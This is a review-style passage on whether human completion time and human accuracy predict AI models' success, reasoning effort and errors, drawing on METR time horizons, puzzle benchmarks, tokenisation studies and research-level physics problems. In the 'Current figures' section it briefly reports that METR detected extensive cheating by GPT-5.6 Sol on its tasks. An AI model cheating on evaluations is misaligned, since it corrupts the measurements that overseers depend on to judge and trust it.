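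Difficulty levels with the same name can differ greatly between puzzles. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 21 logic puzzles, with five examples of each puzzle at each of four levels. At the "normal" level, the model solved every example of Dominosa, Tents and Keen but none of Pattern, Filling or Galaxies. In Solo, a version of Sudoku, it solved all five normal examples and four of the five hard ones, but none of the easy ones. It wrote fewer tokens on the easy examples than on the trivial ones, so it may have failed because of a careless shortcut or a fault in the examples rather than the difficulty of their logic.

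The Solo result also conflicts with the findings of Utsho and colleagues, who tested models that failed almost every Sudoku. Even GPT-5 Pro solved only the lowest level. The two sets of puzzles may have differed in size or in how the researchers wrote them out, and either difference could affect the results even if the rules were the same.

### Predicting errors within a puzzle and between puzzles

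Solution length is the most useful of these measures within a single puzzle if a larger version only requires more of the same kind of move. This is true of the Tower of Hanoi, where the rule for choosing a move stays the same with more disks. It isn't true of river crossings, because a larger boat can allow a simple routine that a smaller one rules out. The difficulty of a river crossing depends more on how few safe choices lead to a solution than on how many trips it takes.

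In comparisons between different puzzles, the chance of an error on each move matters at least as much as the number of moves, and none of the four measures includes it. That chance depends on whether the solver has a reliable routine for the puzzle. A person may have learnt one from a book, a model may have learnt one from its training text, and two models may have learnt routines for different puzzles. Search depth comes closest to accounting for these routines, but only if the researcher knows which parts of the solution the solver can produce without looking ahead.

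None of the model experiments gave the same puzzles to human participants, so we don't know whether people would rank them differently. People might well do better on the 31-move Hanoi than on the 11-move crossing, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. They would almost certainly make mistakes if they had to write out 255 moves without seeing the disks. To predict where a model will fail on a new puzzle, testing it on a few small versions to see how quickly its accuracy falls would be safer than relying on its results on another puzzle of the same length.

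## Human time as a predictor of AI success and effort

Counting moves works only for puzzles, but researchers can time people on almost any task, so they can put a river crossing, a software bug and an expense claim on the same scale. They have used human completion time to support the claims that AI systems are more likely to fail at tasks that take people longer, and that models reason for longer about problems that people think about for longer. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model might write ten times as much about a problem that people solve slowly as about one they solve quickly, and still solve both.

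### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known evidence for the first claim comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Its 228 tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts (an average that gives less weight to very slow ones). METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

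Each agent then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂(human time)

Here P is the probability of success, α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response theory curve with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which P is one half, which equals 2^(α/β).

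Every doubling of human time multiplies the agent's odds of success by the same factor. If the factor is 0.5, an agent with a two-hour horizon has these chances:

| Human time | 1 min | 12 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 99% | 91% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The example is realistic. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimated slopes from METR's data that imply a factor of 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for o3. The curve falls slowly, so an agent with a two-hour horizon still fails about one in eleven tasks that take a person 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

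A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who had never seen the project before, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours, but an experienced colleague might need much less.

METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. Completion time is still an imperfect measure of difficulty because failed attempts don't enter the average, so a task that half the professionals fail can have the same human time as one they all complete.

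### Current figures

GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and The Decoder notes that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

The next result was even less precise. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model tested with the same setup. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Stronger models have come out since. For the best systems, then, human time no longer separates the tasks they can do from the ones they can't, because METR has so few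 of the latter.

### How well time predicts success on software tasks

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for all 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR fits its curve by assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the systems' successes and failures, and fitted a line that could bend to follow the data.

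Human time predicted difficulty well over the whole range, from seconds to about 30 hours, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI system was hardly more likely to fail a task that takes a person 25 minutes than one that takes 3 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

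The bent line also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's straight line on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures, though on many of them the advantage for any single AI system was too small to be sure of. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same curve. Nguyen and Fithian don't explain the flat stretch, but they warn that another could appear among tasks longer than a day, where nobody has data yet.

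They also calculated each system's general ability at the tasks without converting it into human time. When rescaled, the result matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Their own corrected horizons matched less closely. METR's horizons may therefore be a good measure of skill at software tasks even where the conversion into minutes is inaccurate.

A bigger problem for someone delegating a particular task is that a 50% chance of success could mean that the agent solves every task of that length half the time, or that it always solves half of them and never solves the rest. METR reports that GPT-5 fell between these two cases. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around its time horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the remainder. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task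 would have all succeeded or all failed only about 3% of the time.

Across the data, Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI system's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if human time alone determined the odds of success. Most individual results therefore depend on something other than human time, which is a stable property of the task and the system. A single attempt by the system predicts its success on that task better than human time does.

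Human time has predicted AI success less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to questions about videos, where human time and AI success were only weakly correlated. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found time a weak predictor across a wide range of paid work. METR expects time horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

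### Short office tasks that agents fail

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) tests agents on office and creative work done through an ordinary screen, with 108 tasks such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Two annotators timed each task. A task counts as easy for people if it takes less than 30 minutes and hard if it takes more than two hours. It counts as easy for agents if five models earned more than 70% of the available points on average, and hard if they earned less than 30%.

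| Human time | Share of tasks hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 76.3% |

Longer tasks were harder for agents, as the first claim predicts, but only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for them. The evidence about short tasks is thin. If the percentages cover all 108 tasks, there must have been 9 short, 61 medium and 38 long tasks, so the 44.4% would be four tasks and the 11.1% would be one. On that split, 63% of all the tasks were hard for agents. Learning that a task takes people over two hours would raise the estimated chance that it is hard for agents to 76%, a useful but modest increase.

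The contrast with software is clearer in the share of tasks that agents finished completely. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. Based on its horizon and slope, GPT-5, an older model, would be expected to complete about three quarters of METR's 45-minute software tasks. Strict scoring explains part of this very large gap, since an agent had to pass every one of about 27 checks per task. Within the benchmark, agents still completed fewer of the longer tasks. No model finished more than 10% of the tasks that take people 137 to 163 minutes, and none of the models compared finished any that take longer.

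Agents failed some tasks that take people little time, for reasons that human completion time doesn't capture. In one task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a travel website. A person closes it easily, but an agent works from still screenshots, so the close button has moved by the time it clicks. Agents also failed short tasks that required checking an edited video by eye. They did take more steps on tasks that take people longer, so human time predicted how much work an agent would do better than it predicted whether the agent would succeed.

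### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Errors can build up over the moves of a long puzzle, and the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that something similar explains time horizons. In his model, an agent has a fixed chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 33% and 20% in the table above.

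In January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, which allowed the hazard rate (the risk of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far) to rise or fall during a task. It fell for both people and AI systems. Ord accepted this in February and wrote that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If the risk falls over time, anyone supervising an agent would need to watch it most closely in the first hour.

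Zhao, who recounts the dispute, argues that the curve can't support that conclusion because each point on it comes from different tasks. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of two kinds of task and has a constant failure rate within each kind, with a half-life of 30 minutes on one and eight hours on the other. Its average success rate is 58% on one-hour tasks, so increasing task length from near zero to an hour eliminates 42% of its successes. Increasing it from four hours to five lowers average success from 36% to 32%, eliminating only 9% of successes. The failure rate appears to drop sharply because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the kind the agent is good at.

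Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper, and Zhao later proved it. If each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by 0.5 or more, as it does for most models in METR's newer data, then failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task can all produce exactly the same curve, so more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between them.

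Running the same task twice can help show whether the failure rate changes as a task goes on. If the rate is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one run of a two-hour task does. If the rate rises, the two short runs are safer because neither reaches the riskier later part. Zhao therefore looked for the task length at which a single run is as risky as two runs of the original task. A length of more than double the original would point to a falling failure rate, and a length of less than double to a rising one.

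No model's result was clearly more than double, so there was no sign of the decline that Ord and Hamilton had inferred. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the length was clearly less than double, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer data, this was true of three of the five models that allowed the comparison. But when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people, and counted all pairs of runs, it was true of none of the ten strongest models.

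Even the clearer results can be explained in two ways. The failure rate may rise during a task, for example because early mistakes cause later ones. Or a four-hour task may differ in kind from its first hour repeated four times, and difficulty for AI may grow faster than human time. Researchers would need the same task at several lengths to decide between these explanations, and METR's suite doesn't include that. The Tower of Hanoi does come in several lengths, and accuracy on it fell faster than it would with a constant risk of error per move, but few jobs are as repetitive.

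### Reasoning tokens and human response times

The second claim is that human time predicts AI effort. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda et al., 2025) compares the number of reasoning tokens a model used with the time people took on the same problems. The published version covers seven tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and transitive inference, and relies mainly on DeepSeek-R1. Within tasks, the correlation between tokens and human time averaged 0.57, ranging from 0.34 to 0.89. Across tasks, the correlation between average tokens and average human time was 0.97.

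MIT News reported that the kinds of problem that need the most processing from models are "the very same problems" that people take their time with. That is a fair description of kinds of problem, although the correlation of 0.97 rests on only seven points. It would be misleading about individual problems, where a correlation of 0.57 means that human time accounts for about a third of the variation in how much the model writes.

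Critics published three objections in 2026, which Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, summarise:

- Vankov and colleagues argued that models may just have learnt how long an answer to each sort of problem usually is. They changed the reasoning-effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, and accuracy hardly moved on five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about 2 + 2.
- Y. Hu argued that the written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces the answer, in which case its length is a poor measure of effort.
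- Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without working alike, so the correlation tells us nothing about whether models think as people do.

De Varda and colleagues conceded most of the last point. They replied that their claim was that people and models distribute effort in similar ways, not that they use the same procedure. They answered the second objection by saying that the length of a model's text can follow difficulty even if the text is not a faithful record of its reasoning, and that people's accounts of their own thinking are not faithful records either. A model may also write a minimum amount even for trivial sums and still write more as sums get harder.

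The first objection matters most for prediction. If a model has learnt that syllogisms get long answers and sums get short ones, the length of its answers would stop matching human time once the problems were unfamiliar.

### The follow-up studies

Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models on six of the seven tasks at low, medium and high effort. The correlations with human time, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and the model, barely changed with the setting. The setting also barely changed the amount of reasoning, and on arithmetic it made virtually no difference. Hu and Wang read the stable correlations as evidence that models learn during training how to distribute their effort, but they also say that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change how much the models reason.

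Hu and Wang's results on arithmetic are more convincing because they come from a theory of what makes sums hard. A sum should take longer if it has a carry, a third number, a second digit, or a subtraction instead of an addition. They tested each of these on both models, with sums in digits and in words, at all three effort levels. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder version. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's token counts had the same pattern. A learnt habit of writing long answers to sums in general wouldn't produce such fine differences.

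Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, used a task with no correct answers. In the experiment, 1,854 people and six models compared pairs of invented social media posts and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate speech policy. The choice is quick if only one post contains a racist slur. If both contain the same slur, a moderator has to consider the topic, the author and the replies. People took 31% longer over pairs with the same slur, and the models wrote between 51% and 306% more.

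Davidson generated the posts for the experiment and kept them similar in length, so models cannot have memorised the right response length for these decisions, though they may have learnt to write more about close comparisons in general. The correlation between one person's time on a pair and a model's token count was 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to 0.85 to 0.93. Much of that difference is due to noise in how long individual people take, which averaging removes. Still, anyone predicting how a model will treat the next pair of posts has to work from a single case rather than an average.

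In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) asked 120 people and eight models to pick the better of two explanations for a pair of events. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. The two explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that his phone rang during a performance. Such items have no formal structure from which a model could work out how much to write.

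Longer items took people longer because there was more to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length. The remaining correlations between model effort and human time were between 0.23 and 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which isn't trained to reason before answering, reached 0.20 when Arthur prompted it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1's 0.33 was not significantly higher, so training a model to reason may not be what makes its effort resemble people's.

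The match between tokens and human time disappeared in *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), which used made-up Italian words. People and models had to say, for instance, whether *enfi* or *mavinchi* was closer in meaning to *alcolismo* (alcoholism). Across two experiments, two reasoning models and two prompt wordings, the eight correlations between tokens and human time ranged from −0.10 to 0.28, and only one was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce at least one significant result in eight about a third of the time.

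One of the two models was DeepSeek-R1, the model behind the original finding, so the difference must lie in the task or the procedure. Chen and colleagues suggest that Italian speakers get a sense of a made-up word from familiar bits of spelling, while a model receives the word as tokens that may split those bits apart. With only 50 items each, the experiments could have missed a weak relationship.

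| Study | Task | Correlation of reasoning tokens with human time |
|---|---|---|
| de Varda and colleagues | Seven reasoning tasks | 0.34 to 0.89 |
| Hu and Wang | Six of the same tasks | 0.24 to 0.91 |
| Arthur | Choosing an explanation | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Davidson | Content moderation, single decisions | 0.15 to 0.19 |
| Chen and colleagues | Made-up words | −0.10 to 0.28 |

Davidson's figures are not directly comparable with the others, which use the average time of many people on each item.

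### Does longer reasoning predict errors?

All the correlations in the table are about effort. They show that models often write more about problems that take people longer, but not that models will get those problems wrong. The extra reasoning may be what allows a model to get the problem right.

Arthur did look at errors, and people's accuracy was informative about them. People correctly answered 82.5% of the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of those it got wrong. Across all items, people's accuracy correlated at 0.67 with the share of models that answered correctly. However, each item had two options, so people did no better than chance on the items R1 failed. Some of those items may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models were reasoning and hadn't memorised the answers, but a careful reasoner would also get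 a faulty item wrong.

The length of a model's reasoning gives some indication of whether its answer is wrong. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, compared right and wrong answers to the same problem, which rules out the explanation that hard problems produce both long reasoning and mistakes. Models wrote more when they got a problem wrong, so an unusually long response is a reason to doubt the answer. People did the opposite and spent less time on the attempts they got wrong, which makes their quick answers the more suspect ones.

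A model's response time can be only a weak signal of whether its answer is right. On oral surgery exam questions, *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* found that o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds on wrong answers and 2.0 seconds on right ones. The middle half of the wrong answers took 1.8 to 4.5 seconds and the middle half of the right ones took 1.5 to 3.4, so most response times could belong to either. The study measured seconds instead of tokens and didn't time any people.

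Researchers have to measure directly whether a model fails the problems that people are slow to solve, as METR did for software. They can't infer it from the findings that models reason longer on those problems and make more errors when they reason longer, because two positive correlations guarantee a positive third only if their squares add up to more than 1. The correlation between human time and reasoning tokens is 0.57, so the correlation between tokens and errors would have to exceed 0.82, and nothing in the surgery results suggests a link that strong.

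## Questions where people and models find different items hard

The time people take on a task is only a proxy for its difficulty, and for many kinds of work it is a poor one. Researchers can instead give people and models the same questions and compare which ones each group gets wrong. These comparisons usually find some overlap, but they also find questions that most people get right and most models get wrong, and others that models get right and people get wrong.

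### Dutch puzzles that nobody solved

Van Noord and Voors's 200 Dutch puzzles each give three clues that point to one word. Three people tried each puzzle, and Van Noord and Voors grouped the puzzles by how many of the three had solved each one. The table shows what percentage of each group the models solved.

| Model | Nobody solved it (43 puzzles) | One person did (47) | Two did (53) | All three did (57) |
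|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.5 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4 | 50.0 | 68.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5 | 63.5 | 75.8 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 95.3 |

The stronger models did steadily better on puzzles that more people had solved. With maximum reasoning, about half of Sol's errors were on the one-fifth of puzzles that no person solved, so human difficulty helped to predict where it would fail. But Sol still solved 72.5% of those puzzles, while people averaged 54% on the whole set.

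Three people are too few to show that a puzzle is close to impossible. If a third of Dutch speakers would solve it, there is still a 30% chance that all three people fail. Van Noord and Voors looked through the 43 puzzles and found no single reason why people had failed to solve them.

The better of the two people who tried every puzzle got 79 wrong, including 47 left blank because no word that came to mind seemed good enough. A model that reasons before answering can propose many words and check each one against the clues, which may explain why it solves some puzzles that people don't. Turning reasoning off lowered Sol's score by 26 percentage points on the puzzles that none of the three people solved, but by only 8 on those that all three solved.

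### Easy words that models leave out

Language models miss some Spelling Bee words that nearly all players find. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested Qwen3 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on 58 of these *New York Times* puzzles, using 39 combinations of model and settings. Players get seven letters and list as many words as they can, using only those letters and always including a particular one. The newspaper publishes how many of 10,000 players found each word.

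The rank correlation between the words people missed and the words a model missed was between 0.28 and 0.42. Some words were easy for people but very hard for the models. Players found "data" 91.1% of the time, but the models found it only 6.2% of the time. The results for "papa" and "toon" were similar.

These figures probably exaggerate the contrast. Players could consult hints, such as a list of how many words began with each pair of letters. In addition, 30 of the 39 combinations used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and even the largest of these found 23% of all the words at its best setting. But weak models can't explain all of the contrast. "Data" was an answer in five puzzles, so the 39 combinations made 195 attempts to find it, and a miss rate of 93.8% means that 12 succeeded. Even if all 12 successes came from the nine GPT and Claude combinations, those nine would have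 found the word in only 27% of their 45 attempts, whereas GPT-5-mini at its best setting found 68% of words overall.

The models always followed the rule against forbidden letters but had trouble producing the words. Tuck and Verma suggest that a model assigns a low probability to a letter pattern like d-a-t-a when no sentence leads up to it, but they didn't test this.

El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *HUME*, found a higher correlation, 0.52, between the scores of people and nine large language models across 19 combinations of task and language, such as labelling the sentiment of Arabic messages. People and models tended to do well at the same kinds of work. This doesn't show whether they got the same items wrong, and with only 19 points the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8.

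### Letters hidden inside tokens

Questions about spelling can be easy for people and hard for models because a model doesn't receive a word as letters. Suppose it receives "butterfly" as two tokens, "butter" and "fly". A person can find the eighth letter, "l", by counting along the word. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and these lists don't show the letters. To answer, it must have learnt from other text that "butter" has six letters and that the second letter of "fly" is "l".

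The evidence supports this explanation better for questions about position than for questions about counting. *CharBench* (2025) tested models on a large set of such questions, and average accuracy was as low as 43.6% and 32.3% on some tasks. Models were worse at locating a letter when the token containing it was longer. For counting, the way the word was split into tokens mattered little, and errors depended more on the word's length and the number of letters to count. This agrees with the earlier finding that models miscount a long row of "a"s separated by commas, where tokens presumably hide very little.

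Recent models still have trouble with position. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), none of 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting could reliably extract a stretch of text given its position. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes by 6.6 percentage points, although in principle it lets a model write out the letters one by one and compare them.

*SyntaxBench* also found that differences in how English words and random strings split into tokens accounted for the differences in how models handled them. Researchers have usually attributed the latter to familiarity, but the paper cautions against doing so too quickly.

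### Answers that are rare in training text

A language model learns by predicting text, so it may favour a likely answer even when a question has only one correct answer and its likelihood shouldn't matter. For example, in a cipher where every letter stands for the one before it in the alphabet, "dbu" means "cat" and "dbx" means "caw". Someone who works letter by letter finds both equally easy, but a model may find "caw" harder because it is a less common word.

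McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted from how models are trained that they would do worse when the correct output was improbable. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found this effect. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

Those models are now outdated, but the effect persisted in a newer one. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the analysis on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason before answering. o1 did much better than the earlier models on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate when the correct answer was a likely sequence of words, and it used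 fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

Rare answers can be hard for people too. In the Dutch puzzles, both models and people did better when the answer was a word that appears more often in newspapers (correlations of 0.45 and 0.34), because both have to think of the word. Rarity should make a question harder for models than for people mainly when following a procedure gives the answer, as with a cipher, because a person who follows the procedure doesn't have to guess.

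### A striking detail that hides a missing condition

A question can also contain a detail that suggests an answer and distracts from an unstated condition. In the car-wash question, the detail is the 50-metre distance and the condition is that the car has to be at the car wash. The July 2026 collection by Wu and colleagues includes plans to carry water in a slotted spoon and to buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, along with numbers that prompt calculation. The best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided 54.8% of the traps, and models did worse on questions with more numbers.

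Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant common sense but fail to apply it. When they asked four models about the physical fact without the surrounding task, the models recognised the problem in over 90% of the cases they had previously failed. However, in all of these cases the model had mentioned the problem the first time and then gone along with the request anyway, so the result is weak evidence about cases in which the model never noticed the problem.

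*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on the car-wash question with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. In every model, the preference for driving grew with distance, much as it did when the destination was a coffee shop. The car has to be at the car wash at any distance, so a model that applied this condition consistently would prefer driving equally strongly throughout. The need for the car strengthened that preference only somewhat. Six of the models recommended walking at short distances and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

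The famous car-wash question is harder for most of the models tested than for people, but more than a quarter of people also get it wrong. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a blog post by Wunderlich for a company that sells access to models, reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people correctly chose to drive. Careless clicking alone would explain their errors only if 57% of them had picked at random. Of the 53 models, only 5 chose to drive in all ten attempts, and 33 never did.

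Li and colleagues made a better comparison using 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. For example, replacing a couch with a lamp makes the object light enough to carry. Five people judged each version. The table shows how often people and models chose the action that the hidden condition calls for. That action is right in one version and unnecessary in the other.

| | Condition applies | Condition removed |
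|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, so it would get a perfect score on a test made up only of traps, but it often acted on conditions that weren't there. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four of the five people agreed.

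Models missed conditions mainly when an object had to be at the destination. They made the right choice 73% of the time on these questions, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of condition. For example, when asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they correctly chose to drive only 46% of the time.

The pairs also cast doubt on telling models to check first whether a task is possible. This instruction greatly reduced failures in Wu and colleagues' tests, but every task in their collection was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first, it was no better at detecting real conditions, and it acted on absent ones 4.9 percentage points more often.

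### Research that takes experts days or years

Models can now also solve some problems that people find hard. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists and estimated that a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to run programs, got 49 right at an average of $2.33 each.

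One problem is to work out when a black string, a kind of stretched-out black hole, begins to give back information. To solve it, a physicist has to find an earlier paper about a similar object in five dimensions, adapt its equations to four, write a program that handles the points where the equations break down, and read off the answer. A co-author of that earlier paper took about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before AI agents existed, other experts would have needed several days.

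People spend much of that time finding and understanding earlier work, which may be a much smaller obstacle for a model. Without internet access, Astra still solved 46 of the problems, including some that a person could not have understood without looking up the notation. Chandra and colleagues conclude that models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They also doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

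The one problem Astra failed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and it uses some terms in unusual senses. None of the five models solved it, though it doesn't seem to have been Astra's longest problem. Whoever set it could start from the equation, but a solver sees only the curve. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

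Weaker models made mistakes an expert would easily have spotted. On the black-string problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 found the right paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Gemini still solved 34 of the 50 problems, and GLM solved 21. Each model attempted each problem only once, so a second run might change these totals by a few problems.

In mathematics the human times are longer still. Chandra and colleagues say AI agents have solved open problems including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down when the flow starts out smooth, and OpenAI's proof of September 2026 shows that they can. Another of these problems concerns random networks on a grid, in which each link is open with a certain probability. Above a critical probability,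 an endless connected path appears. An AI proof established that no such path exists at exactly the critical probability, in any number of dimensions from two upwards.

Such problems have no human completion time, only a lower bound, because many people had worked on them for decades without solving them. That models have now solved them shows that human difficulty doesn't limit what a model can do, but a list of successes doesn't show how often models succeed. The physics collection is better evidence of how often they do, though only for questions with a definite, checkable answer. Chandra and colleagues find current agents much worse at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to a simpler one when they get stuck, but say that they can't quantify this. Agents also still fail many office tasks that take people less than an hour.

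### When graders disagree

These comparisons make sense only if the human figure measures how hard a question is to answer. Disagreement among people can be mistaken for such a measure. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked schoolchildren's short answers to ten questions. Hardy used agreement between human graders to measure how hard each question was to mark, and tested whether models agreed with the graders more closely on the questions where the graders agreed with one another.

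Hardy concludes that difficulty for people doesn't explain difficulty for models. The estimated effect was 0.00, with a plausible range of −0.27 to 0.28, but with only ten questions, a moderate effect in either direction remains possible. The kind of question did matter, since models agreed with graders less on reading comprehension than on science.

Even a clear result would have been about how hard answers are to mark, which is different from how hard questions are to answer. Few children could name the capital of Burkina Faso, but any two teachers would mark their answers the same way. Most children could say why a character in a story left home, but teachers might disagree about which reasons deserve full marks. Graders also disagree when the marking instructions are vague, which has nothing to do with the pupils or the model.

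The same problem can make a model seem better than people. In one task that El Assadi and colleagues examined, people sorted research papers by subject. Two people's groupings matched no better than chance, and people scored 49.2 against the official categories, while a model scored 84.6. Many of the papers belonged to several fields, so the model may just have been better at reproducing the archive's categories. In another task, people chose the official emotion for a message only 45.8% of the time. One message, from someone who felt like a beginner when customers told dull jokes and expected a laugh, could express sadness, anger or surprise.

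A researcher can often tell the two cases apart by showing people the official answer. People who missed a Dutch puzzle will usually see at once that the word fits all three clues, but those who read the message about the jokes as angry have no reason to accept that it was sad.

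## Whether the mismatch shrinks as models become more capable

The mismatch between what is hard for models and what is hard for people may shrink as models improve, depending on how one measures it. One measure is the rank correlation between human and model difficulty. Another is the easy-item error rate, which is how often a model fails on items that nearly all people get right or expect to be easy. A third is how often a model succeeds on items that people find hard.

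A model's overall capability, its reliability on easy items, and the correlation between its errors and human difficulty don't always improve together. Suppose a model fails 20% of easy items and 80% of hard ones, and its successor fails 1% of each. The successor is better at both, but its errors no longer correlate with human difficulty. If the successor instead failed 20% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, it would be far more capable but no more reliable for someone who gives it only easy work.

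### The first systematic test

Zhou and colleagues published the first systematic test of this question in *Nature* in 2024. They tested 32 models: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta, and twelve BLOOM models from the research project BigScience. Some were raw models, trained only to continue text, while developers had trained the others further to follow instructions.

The models attempted five kinds of task: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams of up to 20 letters, naming the largest city within a certain distance of another, answering science questions from school to graduate level, and doing practical jobs such as rearranging a conference timetable. Zhou and colleagues worded every question in 15 ways that a real user might choose, and collected about 4.2 million answers.

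The comparison of all five tasks uses a 0-to-100 scale of expected failure from the first of two human studies, which surveyed the expectations of mostly non-expert participants. For additions, the scale depends on the number of carries; for anagrams, the number of letters; for geography questions, how little known the city is; and for practical jobs, a combination of text length and amount of editing. The science questions already had human ratings.

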